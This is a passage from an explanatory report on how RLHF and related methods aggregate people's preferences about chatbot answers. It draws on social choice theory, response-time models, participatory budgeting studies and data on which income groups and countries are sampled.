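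If *k* is 5, a strength of 5 in the sixty-forty example is a utility difference of 1, and a strength of 2 is a difference of 0.4. If everyone's less preferred answer has a utility of 0, the average utility is 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B. Always giving B therefore produces 1.67 times as much average utility as always giving A.

Some loss is unavoidable. When each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

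(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

If people choose the worst possible answer over the best in 1% of comparisons, *k* is about 4.6 and this limit is about 2.34. In the worst case, users would get 43% of the average utility they could have had.

A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves exactly this limit. Instead of fitting a score to each answer, developers train the system so that people would prefer its answers at least half the time, on average, to those of any other system that stays equally close to the original model. The guarantee holds for every population in the researchers' framework, however developers sample the pairs. Nash learning would still choose A in the sixty-forty example, since A wins 53% of the comparisons, but it limits how bad such mistakes can be.

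The guarantee for RLHF is weaker. If developers let the system move freely away from the original model, the distortion at the same *k* is more than 2.34 and at most 5.5. But developers normally penalise such movement, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with *k*. The following example uses *k* = 4.6 and has the same structure as the one in the proof.

| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
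|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to the other 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Share who prefer it to Z | 4.6% | 4.9% | |

Suppose the original model almost never gives answer Z, and the developers don't let training change the model enough to make Z common. The trained system then mostly chooses between X and Y. X has about five times Y's average utility, and 70% of people would prefer X in a direct comparison. But if Z appears in the training comparisons several hundred times as often as X or Y, nearly all the evidence about X and Y comes from comparisons with Z. Y beats Z slightly more often than X does, so Y gets the higher score. Z could appear that often if the developers collected comparisons of answers from a very different model.

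Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons use answers sampled from the original model. They show that the distortion has no limit if developers can pair answers in a correlated way, so that some answers are mostly compared with particular others. They therefore question Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting the same formula to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. All these bounds are for the worst possible populations, so real users may lose much less.

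### Evidence from real people

A real reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it scores answers by the features they share instead of fitting a separate score to each one. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. This can happen because the same features also have to fit other comparisons.

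Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) studied this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, using people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. When a model distinguished more features, it lost less information, but there were more disagreements that no single score could fit. For instance, most people may prefer joke A to joke B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

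Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect of sampling in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They estimated how much different groups favoured each option and calculated the Borda scores. In 306 questions, or 20%, they could change the ranking by changing how often each option appeared, and in 136 of those the top option changed. The survey answers were real, but the researchers used a formula to infer the comparisons. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric car, which is quite different from choosing between two chatbot answers.

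Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset of real human comparisons of chatbot answers. People had chosen the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Harmful answer scored above the safe one |
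|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% |

The pooled model was trained without a record of which instruction each person had followed, so its scores weighed helpfulness against harm in proportions nobody had chosen. When the researchers estimated a range of scores for each answer and used the low end, one version of the method cut the rate to 13.4%. The experiment shows that pooling two standards can do damage, but it does not test cases where people following the same instruction have different values.

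### When pooling does little harm

One objection is that most questions people ask a chatbot are not like these examples. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, nearly everyone prefers the formula that works. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, accept that developers can reasonably ignore the problem of adding up preferences when the people comparing answers do not meaningfully disagree. Halpern and colleagues say the standard methods have worked well on such tasks.

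Pooling can also work when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. Small differences in taste may come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant example does not, because one group has far more at stake in one answer.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often pooling goes wrong, using real prompts and chatbot answers but simulated people. There were three types of simulated people, who preferred short, medium and long conversations respectively. A reward model trained on their pooled choices agreed with average utility on 89.6% of the test pairs. When the researchers trained it only on choices that all three types agreed on, agreement rose to 93.9%. They also tried *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains the chatbot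 on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Agreement was lower, at 67.4% with the pooled choices and 71.7% with only the unanimous ones.

This is fairly good news for pooling, since the pooled reward model was right about nine times in ten even though the simulated people had opposing tastes. But they disagreed only about length, and the remaining errors would matter more if they fell mostly on contested subjects such as abortion or end-of-life care. *PEBS* also warns that a single reward model can be accurate overall but predict individuals' choices less well.

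### Current practice

Researchers still commonly pool comparisons. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues described fitting one reward model to a set of preferences as the standard step. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove bias from reward models, also fits a single Bradley-Terry model to a public dataset of preferences. Neither documents how much the leading companies rely on pooling in their newest systems.

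Halpern and colleagues add that in many prominent systems, developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the scores. In the sixty-forty example, this turns A's 53% into 100%. With enough data, it also changes the voting rule, ranking answers by how many others they beat. The blunt answer about the novel would then win whether or not the second vague answer was included, but a narrow majority would count as much as a unanimous vote.

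Some newer methods keep track of who made each comparison. One approach trains a separate system for each type of person, which takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, *BA-DPO* (2026) proposes training a single system and adding a number for each person to capture a personal bias, such as a liking for long answers. This can separate people who like long answers from those who don't. But if everyone likes them equally, the comparisons can't show whether length is a bias to remove or something people value.

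## Measuring strength of preference without money

Willingness to pay gives richer people more influence, and pooling people's comparisons hides most of the difference between strong and weak preferences. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure strength of preference without money, and each depends on an assumption about how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's.

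### Two annotators and no price

Suppose two annotators, Anna and Ben, compare many pairs of answers like A and B. Anna chooses answers like A 88% of the time, and Ben chooses answers like B 73% of the time. In the logit model, Anna's gap is then 2 and Ben's is 1. But each gap is the person's strength of preference multiplied by how consistently they choose, and we can't work out either number from the choices alone.

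| | Fitted gap | If both are equally consistent | If Anna is four times as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who prefers A | 2 | strength 2 × consistency 1 | strength 1 × consistency 2 |
| Ben, who prefers B | 1 | strength 1 × consistency 1 | strength 2 × consistency 0.5 |
| Better answer in total | | A | B |

Ben's choices would look the same whether he cares less than Anna or cares more but is judging answers at the end of a long shift.

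Travel researchers avoid this problem by dividing the number for time by the number for cost, which cancels out the effect of consistency. If Anna and Ben had also chosen between answers at different prices, and a pound mattered equally to both, the same division could show that Anna would pay £1 to get A and Ben £2 to get B. But if a pound mattered half as much to Ben because he was richer, he would pay £4 for the same strength of preference, so the measure would again depend on income.

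Pooling everyone's comparisons creates a different error. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proves that when the differences between answers follow a bell curve, standard training averages people's tastes but gives more weight to people whose choices vary more. So a consistent annotator appears to care more if developers fit a model to each person separately, but gets less weight if they pool everyone's comparisons.

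### How long people take to decide

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers evidence about two answers until one seems clearly better. The evidence starts at zero, drifts towards the better answer at a speed *v*, which is the difference in utility, and jitters at random on the way. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a threshold *b*, and B when it reaches −*b*:

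chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*bv*))

This is the logit formula again, and choices still reveal only *b* times *v*. Decision time helps to separate *b* from *v*. If one person cares twice as much as another but has half the threshold, the two choose A equally often, but the first decides in a quarter of the time.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this model to estimate average utility from anonymous annotators, even if each makes only one choice. They first estimate the threshold from how rare very fast answers are. They then convert each response time into an estimate of strength of preference, count it as positive if the person chose A and negative if they chose B, and take the average. Individual estimates can be far off, but they prove that the average estimate approaches the true average as the data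 grow.

In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A with a strength of 2 and 40% prefer B with a strength of 5. Under this model, B's supporters would decide in about half the time A's supporters take. If their strength were 50 instead of 5, they would decide in about a nineteenth of the time A's supporters take, although their choices would hardly change. With unlimited data, the method would find the answer with the highest average utility, which no method can guarantee from choices alone.

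The researchers tested the method on nearly 13,800 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They first estimated each person's tastes separately, then tried to recover the average of those tastes without using information about who made each choice. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times was about 4 degrees from the direction of that average, while estimates from choices alone were 6 or 7 degrees off. The improvement is small, and it comes from choices about money rather than chatbot answers. Standard AI datasets don't yet record response times.

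The method compares people by assuming they all have the same threshold and the same amount of random jitter. If Ben is just hasty, the method will overstate how much he cares. An annotator comparing two long answers also spends much of the time reading them, so the researchers discuss ways to adjust for time that people don't spend deciding.

### Ranking each person's own answers

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) groups the comparisons, for instance by annotator, and ranks those in each group from fastest to slowest, to avoid measuring one person's speed against another's. It then trains a reward model to give the chosen answer the higher score, with larger gaps for faster choices.

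Suppose Anna makes three choices in 4, 7 and 12 seconds, and Ben makes three in 20, 35 and 60. Both sets of times produce the same ranking, so Ben's slower pace doesn't affect the result. In simulations with annotators who worked at different speeds, the method matched the accuracy of standard training while using 61% to 83% as much data.

The method fits one set of utilities to everyone, so it doesn't need to compare the strength of Anna's preferences with the strength of Ben's. This is useful when they share the same tastes and the developer wants to know how much better one answer is than another. But it doesn't settle disagreements. If Anna's fastest choice was A over B and Ben's was B over A, both choices rank first, and the ranks can't show who cares more.

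### Counting only which answer people chose

Aouad and colleagues discard strength of preference. In standard training, developers look for scores that predict the size of each majority. With the *sign estimator*, they look for scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, whatever the size of the gaps between scores.

This can still recover the order of average utilities if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes A more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. If A and B have the same average utility, these differences cancel and people's choices split evenly. If A's average is higher, most choices go to A, so the majority's favourite in each pair is the answer with the higher average utility.

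The researchers tested the method on simulated people modelled on real ones, without making their tastes symmetric. The method ranked 8% of pairs differently from average utility, compared with 12% for standard training. But its scores show only which answer is better, not by how much, and it may need more data. The researchers' guarantee requires about eight times as many comparisons to halve the error, whereas four times is usual in statistics.

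The symmetry assumption rules out the cases where strength matters most. In the sixty-forty example, A's supporters are 2.8 above the average and B's are 4.2 below it, so tastes aren't symmetric. The sign estimator wrongly picks A, as standard training does. Aouad and colleagues criticise standard training for this mistake in a similar example, but their method would make it too.

### Giving everyone the same range

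A developer with enough comparisons from each person could rescale each person's utilities so that their least favourite answer scores 0 and their favourite scores 1. This removes the effect of how consistently each person chooses. If Anna became twice as consistent, all her fitted gaps would double, including the one between her favourite and least favourite answers, so her rescaled scores would stay the same.

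But rescaling also removes differences in how much people have at stake. Suppose two American students ask the chatbot for advice on college applications. One needs the Pell Grant, and her preference for an answer that mentions it has a strength of 10. The other is well-off, and his preference for an answer without it has a strength of 1. After rescaling, both preferences have a strength of 1, so the two answers tie.

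The result also depends on which other answers are on the list. Suppose the developer adds an insulting answer, which each student places 10 below the worse of the original two. The gap between the original answers is now 10/20, or 0.5, for the student who needs the grant, and 1/11, or about 0.09, for the well-off one, so the answer that mentions the grant wins. The insult gives the two students a common reference point because both dislike it equally, but the developer couldn't learn from their choices that they do.

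### Giving everyone the same budget

In *quadratic voting*, everyone gets the same number of credits to spend on votes across several questions. One vote on a question takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. If every vote took 1 credit, people would do best to spend everything on the question they cared about most. Because each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last, they do better to cast votes in proportion to how much they care about each question, at least if a vote is equally likely to change the result on every question.

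For example, someone with 100 credits who cares about two questions with strengths of 3 and 4 would spend 36 credits on 6 votes for the first question and 64 credits on 8 votes for the second. Someone who cares ten times as much about both would buy the same number of votes on each. How people spend their credits shows which question matters more to each person, but not whether the questions matter more to one person than to another.

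*Participatory value evaluation* applies a similar idea to public spending. Participants see a list of projects and their expected effects, and choose which ones the government should fund. Together the projects cost more than the government can afford. Each participant allocates the same public budget, so a rich participant can't outbid a poor one. Researchers then estimate utilities from the choices and add them up.

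The limit can be something other than money. *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, a study in which 30,000 Dutch people advised their government on relaxing Covid restrictions, mentions pressure on the health care system as another possible limit. An AI developer could similarly let each user choose only a few changes to a chatbot from a longer list.

*Elicitation and Aggregation of Preferences through Hypothetical Allocation of Public Budget* (Collewet, 2022) argues that asking people to allocate a hypothetical public budget makes their utilities comparable. The task does give everyone the same advisory role. But it also gives the same budget to a parent whose child crosses a dangerous road every day and to someone who never goes there, even though the parent has far more at stake.

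*A micro-econometric framework for Participatory Value Evaluation* (Dekker, Koster and Mouter, 2024) uses a statistical model that gives every household equal weight and assumes the same amount of noise in everyone's choices, so it too treats Anna and Ben as equally consistent. In one version of the method, participants can also raise or cut taxes. Private income then matters again, because the same tax increase is harder for a poor household to pay.

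### Sixteen projects around Amsterdam

*Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2021) compared the method with a conventional appraisal of 16 transport projects in the Amsterdam region. The projects would have cost €386.5 million in total. Participants had €100 million to spend and could leave money for the following year. Of 9,607 people recruited in 2017 and 2018, 2,498 completed the task.

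For the conventional appraisal, the researchers valued the same effects at official Dutch prices, including €9 for an hour of travel time and €2.6 million for preventing a death. The table shows the eight projects with the highest net benefits in that appraisal.

| Project | Type | Rank in conventional appraisal | Rank from citizens' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyover on the A10 motorway | Car | 1 | 13 |
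| Extension of a road to the Science Park | Car | 2 | 6 |
| Faster road connection in Zaandam | Car | 3 | 15 |
| Extra lane on the Bovenkerkerweg | Car | 4 | 12 |
| Five more police officers for traffic | Safety | 5 | 4 |
| Car tunnel by the Vondelpark | Safety | 6 | 1 |
| Pedestrian tunnel in Ilpendam | Safety | 7 | 2 |
| Traffic lessons for children | Safety | 8 | 3 |

The two methods gave similar results when comparing deaths with injuries. Preventing one death was worth as much as preventing about 8.3 severe injuries in the citizens' choices and 8.7 at official prices. The results for travel time differed much more. At official prices, saving a million minutes every working day was worth as much as preventing about 14 deaths a year. The citizens' choices implied that the same saving was worth less than a third as much as preventing one death a year, although the estimate for time was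 too imprecise to rule out zero.

Removing income can't explain much of this difference, because the conventional appraisal already used one value of time for everyone. The participants' written reasons suggest that they were judging what a government should do, as well as what they would gain. For one cycle route, just over half the reasons were about promoting cycling or getting people out of their cars, aims that the project description hadn't mentioned. For the extra police officers, more people said that enforcing traffic law was right in itself than said it would improve safety. Participants also knew things that officials didn't, for example that people in Ilpendam ran across a busy road against a red light to catch the bus.

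The ranking is uncertain because the model's estimates of the probability that each project would do more good than saving the money for the next year ranged only from 31% to 56%. The car tunnel and the traffic lessons together cost €90 million, so people who chose both revealed little about their preferences among the other projects. The sample also contained too many men, older people and people with high incomes, and giving participants equal budgets does not help people who never take part.

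### Why people exaggerate

All these methods work less well if people misrepresent their preferences. Suppose a company asks its staff whether they want its chatbot to be blunt or tactful, and how strongly, then adds up the answers. Anna prefers blunt with a strength of 2 and Ben prefers tactful with a strength of 1, so blunt wins if both answer honestly. Ben can change the result by saying 10, and Anna can change it back by saying 100. If the company sets a maximum, both will report that maximum, and the total becomes a count of votes.

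Real payments can discourage exaggeration. Suppose Anna would pay up to £20 for one option and Ben up to £10 for another, and anyone whose report changes the result must pay what the others lose by it. If Ben exaggerates and wins, he pays £20 for something worth £10 to him. But a richer Ben might be willing to pay £20 for something that matters less to him than to Anna, so payments that discourage exaggeration also bring back the influence of income. Appraisers' surveys lack this protection because respondents don't pay for the hypothetical trips they are asked about.

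Giving everyone equal credits also discourages exaggeration, since anyone who uses more on one question has fewer left for the others. People can still gain by guessing which votes will be close and saving their credits for those. Response times do little to prevent exaggeration once annotators know that clicking quickly makes their preference count for more.

### Rules that leave no reason to exaggerate

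A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two such rules for an AI system that answers many queries. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the answers.

Under one rule, people vote on each query separately. They report only which answer they prefer, so Ben can't exaggerate how much he cares, and an extra vote for an answer never makes the system less likely to give it. The other rule is *random dictatorship*, in which a lottery with fixed odds picks one person and the system follows that person's preferences. Lying can't help, because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks them. Developers don't have to run the lottery, since they can train one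 system that gives everyone the same utility on average as the lottery would, or as close to it as they like.

Both rules discard information about how strongly people hold their preferences. In the sixty-forty example, random dictatorship with equal odds for everyone selects A 60% of the time, however much B's supporters care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit when a few people care strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees.

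If people judge the same kinds of queries that the system later answers, standard training on pooled comparisons gives everyone the same average utility as picking a random annotator for each query and copying their choice. If annotators also choose without noise, the method is strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by misreporting their preferences. Standard training is harder to manipulate because of this equivalence to copying a random annotator, but it also understates strong preferences for the same reason.

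The researchers calculated the losses using real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable total, because these data contained few cases of a strong minority facing a mild majority. This is encouraging, but the researchers estimated the strength of each person's preferences from that person's own choices, so a careful annotator would again look like one who cares more. If the people with most at stake were also the least consistent, these estimates would miss cases where a minority felt strongly.

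Developers can therefore use a unit that doesn't depend on income, but they still have to decide how to compare one person's strength of preference with another's. If the choice of answer became ten times as important to Ben, he would still have one vote, the same number of credits and a scale from 0 to 1. If he also became a tenth as consistent, he would choose each answer as often as before. A developer might be able to detect the change from his response times, but only by assuming that Ben and Anna are equally cautious.

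## Whose preferences count, and with what weight, in an AI objective

HM Treasury gives standing to residents of the United Kingdom, so British analysts know whose gains and losses to count before they measure anything. Even a council planning a local road has to consider whether the road will significantly affect the rest of the country. AI developers could likewise specify in advance whose preferences count. If they don't, the people who supply the judgements get standing by default.

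### Annotators and users

In the usual theory, set out by Halpern and colleagues, each comparison comes from a randomly drawn member of a target population. In practice the annotators are often contractors, and Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a system trained on the pooled judgements of an unrepresentative group of them does not follow society's preferences. Some developers replace annotators with written principles or with another AI model that makes the comparisons. Rawat points out that the preferences then no longer trace back to any sample of people, which makes it harder to say who has standing.

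Public evidence is better on users, whose feedback developers can also collect. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center and found that about half use chatbots, including 41% of people with lower incomes, 49% with middle incomes and 66% with upper incomes. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that household use in June 2025 ranged from 40% at incomes under $25,000 to 77% at $150,000 or more. In its *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), Anthropic surveyed regular users of its Claude chatbot and found that about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

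The differences between countries are larger. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts AI use at 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap is widening. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between use and GDP across 147 economies. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude use was 4.6 times what population would predict in Singapore and 0.2 times in Nigeria. A random sample of Claude use would therefore contain 23 times as much use per person from Singapore as from Nigeria.

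In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that GDP per capita explained well why people use Claude more in some countries than in others. It estimated that 1% more GDP per capita goes with 0.7% more use per person, so people in a country with ten times the GDP per capita would use Claude about five times as much. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the company's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Within the United States, use is becoming more even, and Anthropic expects the states to converge in two to five years if the trend continues.

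### Sampling as a weight

Suppose half of a population is rich and half is poor, and 70% of the poor but only 40% of the rich prefer a tactful chatbot to a blunt one. Overall, 55% of the population prefers the tactful chatbot. But if 80% of the comparisons come from rich people, only 46% of the choices favor the tactful chatbot, so the developer trains a blunt one. Rich people's preferences have counted four times as much as poor people's because of who was sampled, although nobody chose that weighting.

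The weight that sampling gives to each member of a group is

weight = group's share of the comparisons / group's share of the population

Epoch AI, a research organisation, surveyed Americans in March and April 2026 about which AI services they had used in the past week. Its figures show what the weights would be if each developer asked every weekly user for one comparison.

| Household income | Share of US adults | Weight, Claude users | Weight, ChatGPT users | Weight, Meta AI users |
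|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 24% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.34 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 26% | 0.53 | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| $100,000 or more | 50% | 1.60 | 1.21 | 0.73 |

Among Claude users, a person in the top group would count six times as much as one in the bottom group. Adding up unweighted pounds favours the wellbeing of someone with four times another person's income to about the same degree, if the elasticity of marginal utility is 1.3. Among Meta AI users, a person in the bottom group would count more than one in the top group. The Claude figures come from only 201 people. Epoch AI asked people what they used, which doesn't show whose feedback the companies train on, so none of these weights describes actual training data.

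A developer who knows the annotators' incomes can correct the tilt by dividing each comparison by its group's weight, much as the British researchers reweighted travellers to match the National Travel Survey. With few poor people in the sample, the result then depends heavily on those few. Reweighting also assumes that poor users want the same things as poor people who don't use chatbots. That may be wrong, since six in ten of the non-users whom Gottfried and colleagues surveyed gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them. More lower-income adults also expected AI to affect them badly over the next twenty years than well (32% to 17%), while more upper-income adults expected it to affect them well than badly (34% to 24%).

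The developer also has to choose which population to match. Matching American adults would still give Nigerians' preferences almost no weight. The pool of raters can also differ by subject, for instance if programmers judge answers about code and nurses judge answers about medicine. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that standard training then weights people's preferences differently for each kind of question.

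### How spending power can return

Comparisons don't record what anyone would pay, but richer people may still have more influence. If a developer collects ratings during conversations, people who have longer conversations can give more of them. Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations that usually do such tasks, and found that conversations matched to occupations in the best-paid third had 1.53 times as many turns as those matched to occupations in the worst-paid third. Developers also have a commercial reason to attend more to subscribers than to free users. Neither the usage figures nor the incentive shows what companies do with feedback, so it is an inference that either affects training.

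Auctions would be a more direct route. Rawat mentions proposals for combining several groups' reward models using rules modeled on Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which discourage people from exaggerating their preferences. The same idea could apply to a chatbot's individual answers.

The two students who disagreed about mentioning the Pell Grant had preferences of strength 10 (the student who needs it) and 1 (the well-off student). Suppose the well-off student's family has eight times the income of the other's, and the elasticity of marginal utility is 1.3. If the student who needs the grant would pay £1 for each unit of strength, the well-off student would pay about £15. A chatbot that weighed their preferences by willingness to pay would then leave the grant out, because the well-off student would pay about £15 in total and the other only £10.

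The well-off student pays the developer £10, the amount the other student loses. This is the compensation test again, because he could compensate her but doesn't. An auction among companies would raise a further problem, since a drug company and a patients' charity might both bid to influence an answer about a treatment, while the patient who reads it bids nothing.

### Putting the worst-served group first

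Developers can also choose weights openly. *MaxMin-RLHF*, a 2024 method that Rawat describes as explicitly egalitarian, estimates separate rewards for different types of people, then trains the system to raise the average reward of whichever type is doing worst. A milder approach applies a *concave* curve to each group's reward before adding them up, so that each extra unit counts for less the more a group already has. This is the prioritarian rule from project appraisal, with gamma again setting how much extra priority the worse off receive. Applying the curve to the pooled score instead would leave the ranking of answers unchanged.

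The sixty-forty example illustrates these rules. A's supporters have a strength of 2 and B's have a strength of 5. Suppose the question comes up many times, the system can vary its answer, and each person's less preferred answer is worth 0 to them.

| Rule | How often the system gives A | Average reward, A's supporters | Average reward, B's supporters | Average reward, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
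| Highest average (gamma = 0) | 0% | 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Gamma = 1 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gamma = 2 | 66% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Worst-served group first | 71% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Supporters of answer A now get something, because the objective gives priority to people who receive little reward. But as that priority rises, people who care less about the answer get their way more often, because even their favourite answer gives them little reward. Using a standard value of time for all travellers has a similar fault, since it favours those who gain least from saving an hour.

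For the two students, the rule has the perverse result that the system would mention the Pell Grant in only 9% of its answers to equalise their rewards, although the student who needs it has ten times as much at stake. The rule favours the well-off student because the chatbot can do so little for him. If the developer measured how well each student's life was going, instead of how much reward the chatbot gave them, the poorer student would get priority and the system would always mention the grant. The developer would need information about users' lives to do this, which comparisons of answers don't contain.

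### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximizing the average while ruling out systems that leave anyone too badly off. They compare each person's outcome with what they would get from a system that picks between two answers by tossing a coin. In the sixty-forty example, always giving B leaves A's supporters 1 unit below the coin toss. If nobody may do worse than the coin toss, the system has to give each answer half the time. If each person may lose up to 20% of the most they could have gained, the system can give B 60% of the time, but this achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement in the average over the coin toss.

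The limits reduce overall preference satisfaction much less when a system handles many kinds of questions, because they apply to a person's total across all of them. Suppose the same people face a choice between C and D as often as the one between A and B, and A's supporters prefer C with a strength of 5 while B's supporters prefer D with a strength of 1. If the system always gives B and C, both groups do better than they would under a coin toss, so the limit doesn't reduce overall satisfaction at all. Defenders of project appraisal also hope that gains and losses even out, but here the developer would check that they do.

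Mathematically, a limit on harm works by raising the weights of people who would otherwise be harmed beyond it. In the example with one question, the combined weight of A's supporters rises from 0.6 to 1, at which point A and B tie and the system can mix them. A developer who uses this method picks the worst acceptable result and calculates the weight from it, whereas an appraiser picks the weight first and accepts whatever distribution results.

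Requiring that each person do no worse than a coin toss between the two answers also avoids part of the problem of comparing people's strengths of preference. If Ben's fitted preferences are all twice as large because he answers more consistently, he stays on the same side of that limit. The same is true of a limit set at a percentage of what each person could gain. But the developer still has to compare strengths of preference to choose among the systems that pass, and doing no worse than a coin toss is weak protection if one of the two answers is dangerous.

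Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these limits on the same four sets of choices used to test random dictatorship, about kidneys, donated food, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They described the options with 5 to 20 features and estimated how much each participant cared about each feature. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, the rule with the highest average, standard training and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than the coin toss. A limit on harm removed these cases, but the average fell as the limit tightened. Most of that fall came from protecting a small number of people.

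Participants often wanted opposite things in the trolley problems and the chatbot data, while in the kidney and food data they mostly wanted the same things but differed in how strongly they wanted them. Limits on harm should therefore matter less in the kidney and food cases, though the researchers reported the effect of different limits in detail only for the chatbot answers.

### Giving people different answers

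Personalisation avoids much of this. If the system can tell the two groups apart and gives each its favourite answer, the average reward in the sixty-forty example rises from 2.0, for the best single answer, to 3.2. Personalisation resembles the reviewers' proposal to divide British travellers into income groups, since both keep people's preferences separate instead of averaging them at the start. But the income groups must all share one road, while two people can receive different answers about their novels.

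Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a more general argument for training a system to predict the facts and applying people's preferences afterwards. Suppose an AI system estimates the chance that a mole is cancerous, and the user has to decide whether to see a doctor. The user should go if the chance is above

cost of a needless visit / (cost of a needless visit + cost of missing a cancer)

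Someone who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless doctor's visit should go if the chance of cancer is above 10%, while someone who considers them equally bad should go only if it is above 50%. A system that recommends a visit whenever the chance is above 30% gives the first person bad advice when the chance is 20%, and the second person bad advice when it is 40%. If the system reports the chance instead, both can decide correctly.

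Gans also shows that, under certain conditions, building one set of preferences into training makes a model learn fewer distinctions, and nobody can restore the lost ones later. The argument assumes that users can apply their own preferences. When this takes too much effort, Gans finds that built-in preferences can serve them better. Many users may be in this position, since only about a fifth of the American adults surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot.

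Personalisation fails when people share the outcome. If two doctors use systems that follow their own priorities, the systems may recommend different patients for the same kidney, so the hospital still needs one rule. Even an answer to a single user can affect others, such as the tenant when a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter.

### Leaving redistribution to others

Some economists would tell a government to choose the project with the largest unweighted total benefit and redistribute through taxes. An AI developer can't tax its users, but it can redistribute through its prices. Suppose one version of a chatbot is worth £10 a month to each rich user and £4 to each poor one, and another is worth £6 to both. The developer could offer the first version, raise rich users' monthly subscriptions by £4 and cut poor users' by £2. Every user would be as well off as with the second version,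 and the developer would have £2 a month left for each pair of one rich and one poor user.

This is a good reason not to make a chatbot's answers worse for rich users when a discount would help poor users more. But the developer has to know who is rich, and it can't cut the price for people who already use a free version, just as a toll discount can't help drivers on a road without tolls. A discount based on income also wouldn't help when people with the same income want different answers.

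A government can tax the users and the company, and could in principle compensate poor users in the same country. Compensation across countries is much less plausible. If a system suits users in Singapore better than users in Nigeria, no government can tax the first group to pay the second. The same problem arises with damage from climate change. A government would also have to notice the loss, and a student who never hears about the Pell Grant is unlikely to report missing out on it.

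The tax argument is weakest as a defence of unrepresentative sampling. On this argument, a developer should choose the option with the largest total benefit and share the gains out afterwards, but a developer who has asked few poor people about their preferences doesn't know what each option's total is.

### People who are affected but never asked

Transport economists worry about pass-through, in which a traveller's saving ends up with a landlord or an employer. The same could happen with AI tools that save time at work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, among workers who had used AI at work in the past week, 31% said it had saved them one to two hours and a quarter said less than an hour. They may have gone home earlier, or their employers may have given them more to do. If employers keep the benefit, giving extra weight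 to low-paid workers' judgements of these tools could mostly help the employers. This is an inference from transport, because the published figures cover hours saved, not who gained from them.

The parallel is weaker for private use. Someone who gets a good recipe or a clear explanation of a medical letter probably keeps most of the benefit, as leisure travellers do. In Anthropic's data, personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

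A more serious problem is that the total omits some people's losses. Suppose a recruiter compares two AI summaries of a job application and prefers the shorter one because it saves her five minutes. That summary leaves out the applicant's explanation for a gap in employment, and the applicant doesn't get an interview. Pass-through moves a benefit that appraisers have already counted, whereas nobody has counted the applicant's loss. Road appraisers avoid this omission by estimating the noise for residents near a new road, including those who never drive on it.

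Developers can ask annotators to consider everyone an answer affects, and many annotators may do so anyway. The participants who judged the kidney cases were choosing on behalf of patients. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measured harm in those cases by how far the system's decisions departed from what the participants wanted. Their limits would protect a participant whose views the system overrides, but not a patient who goes without a kidney.

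## Preferences that a total should perhaps leave out

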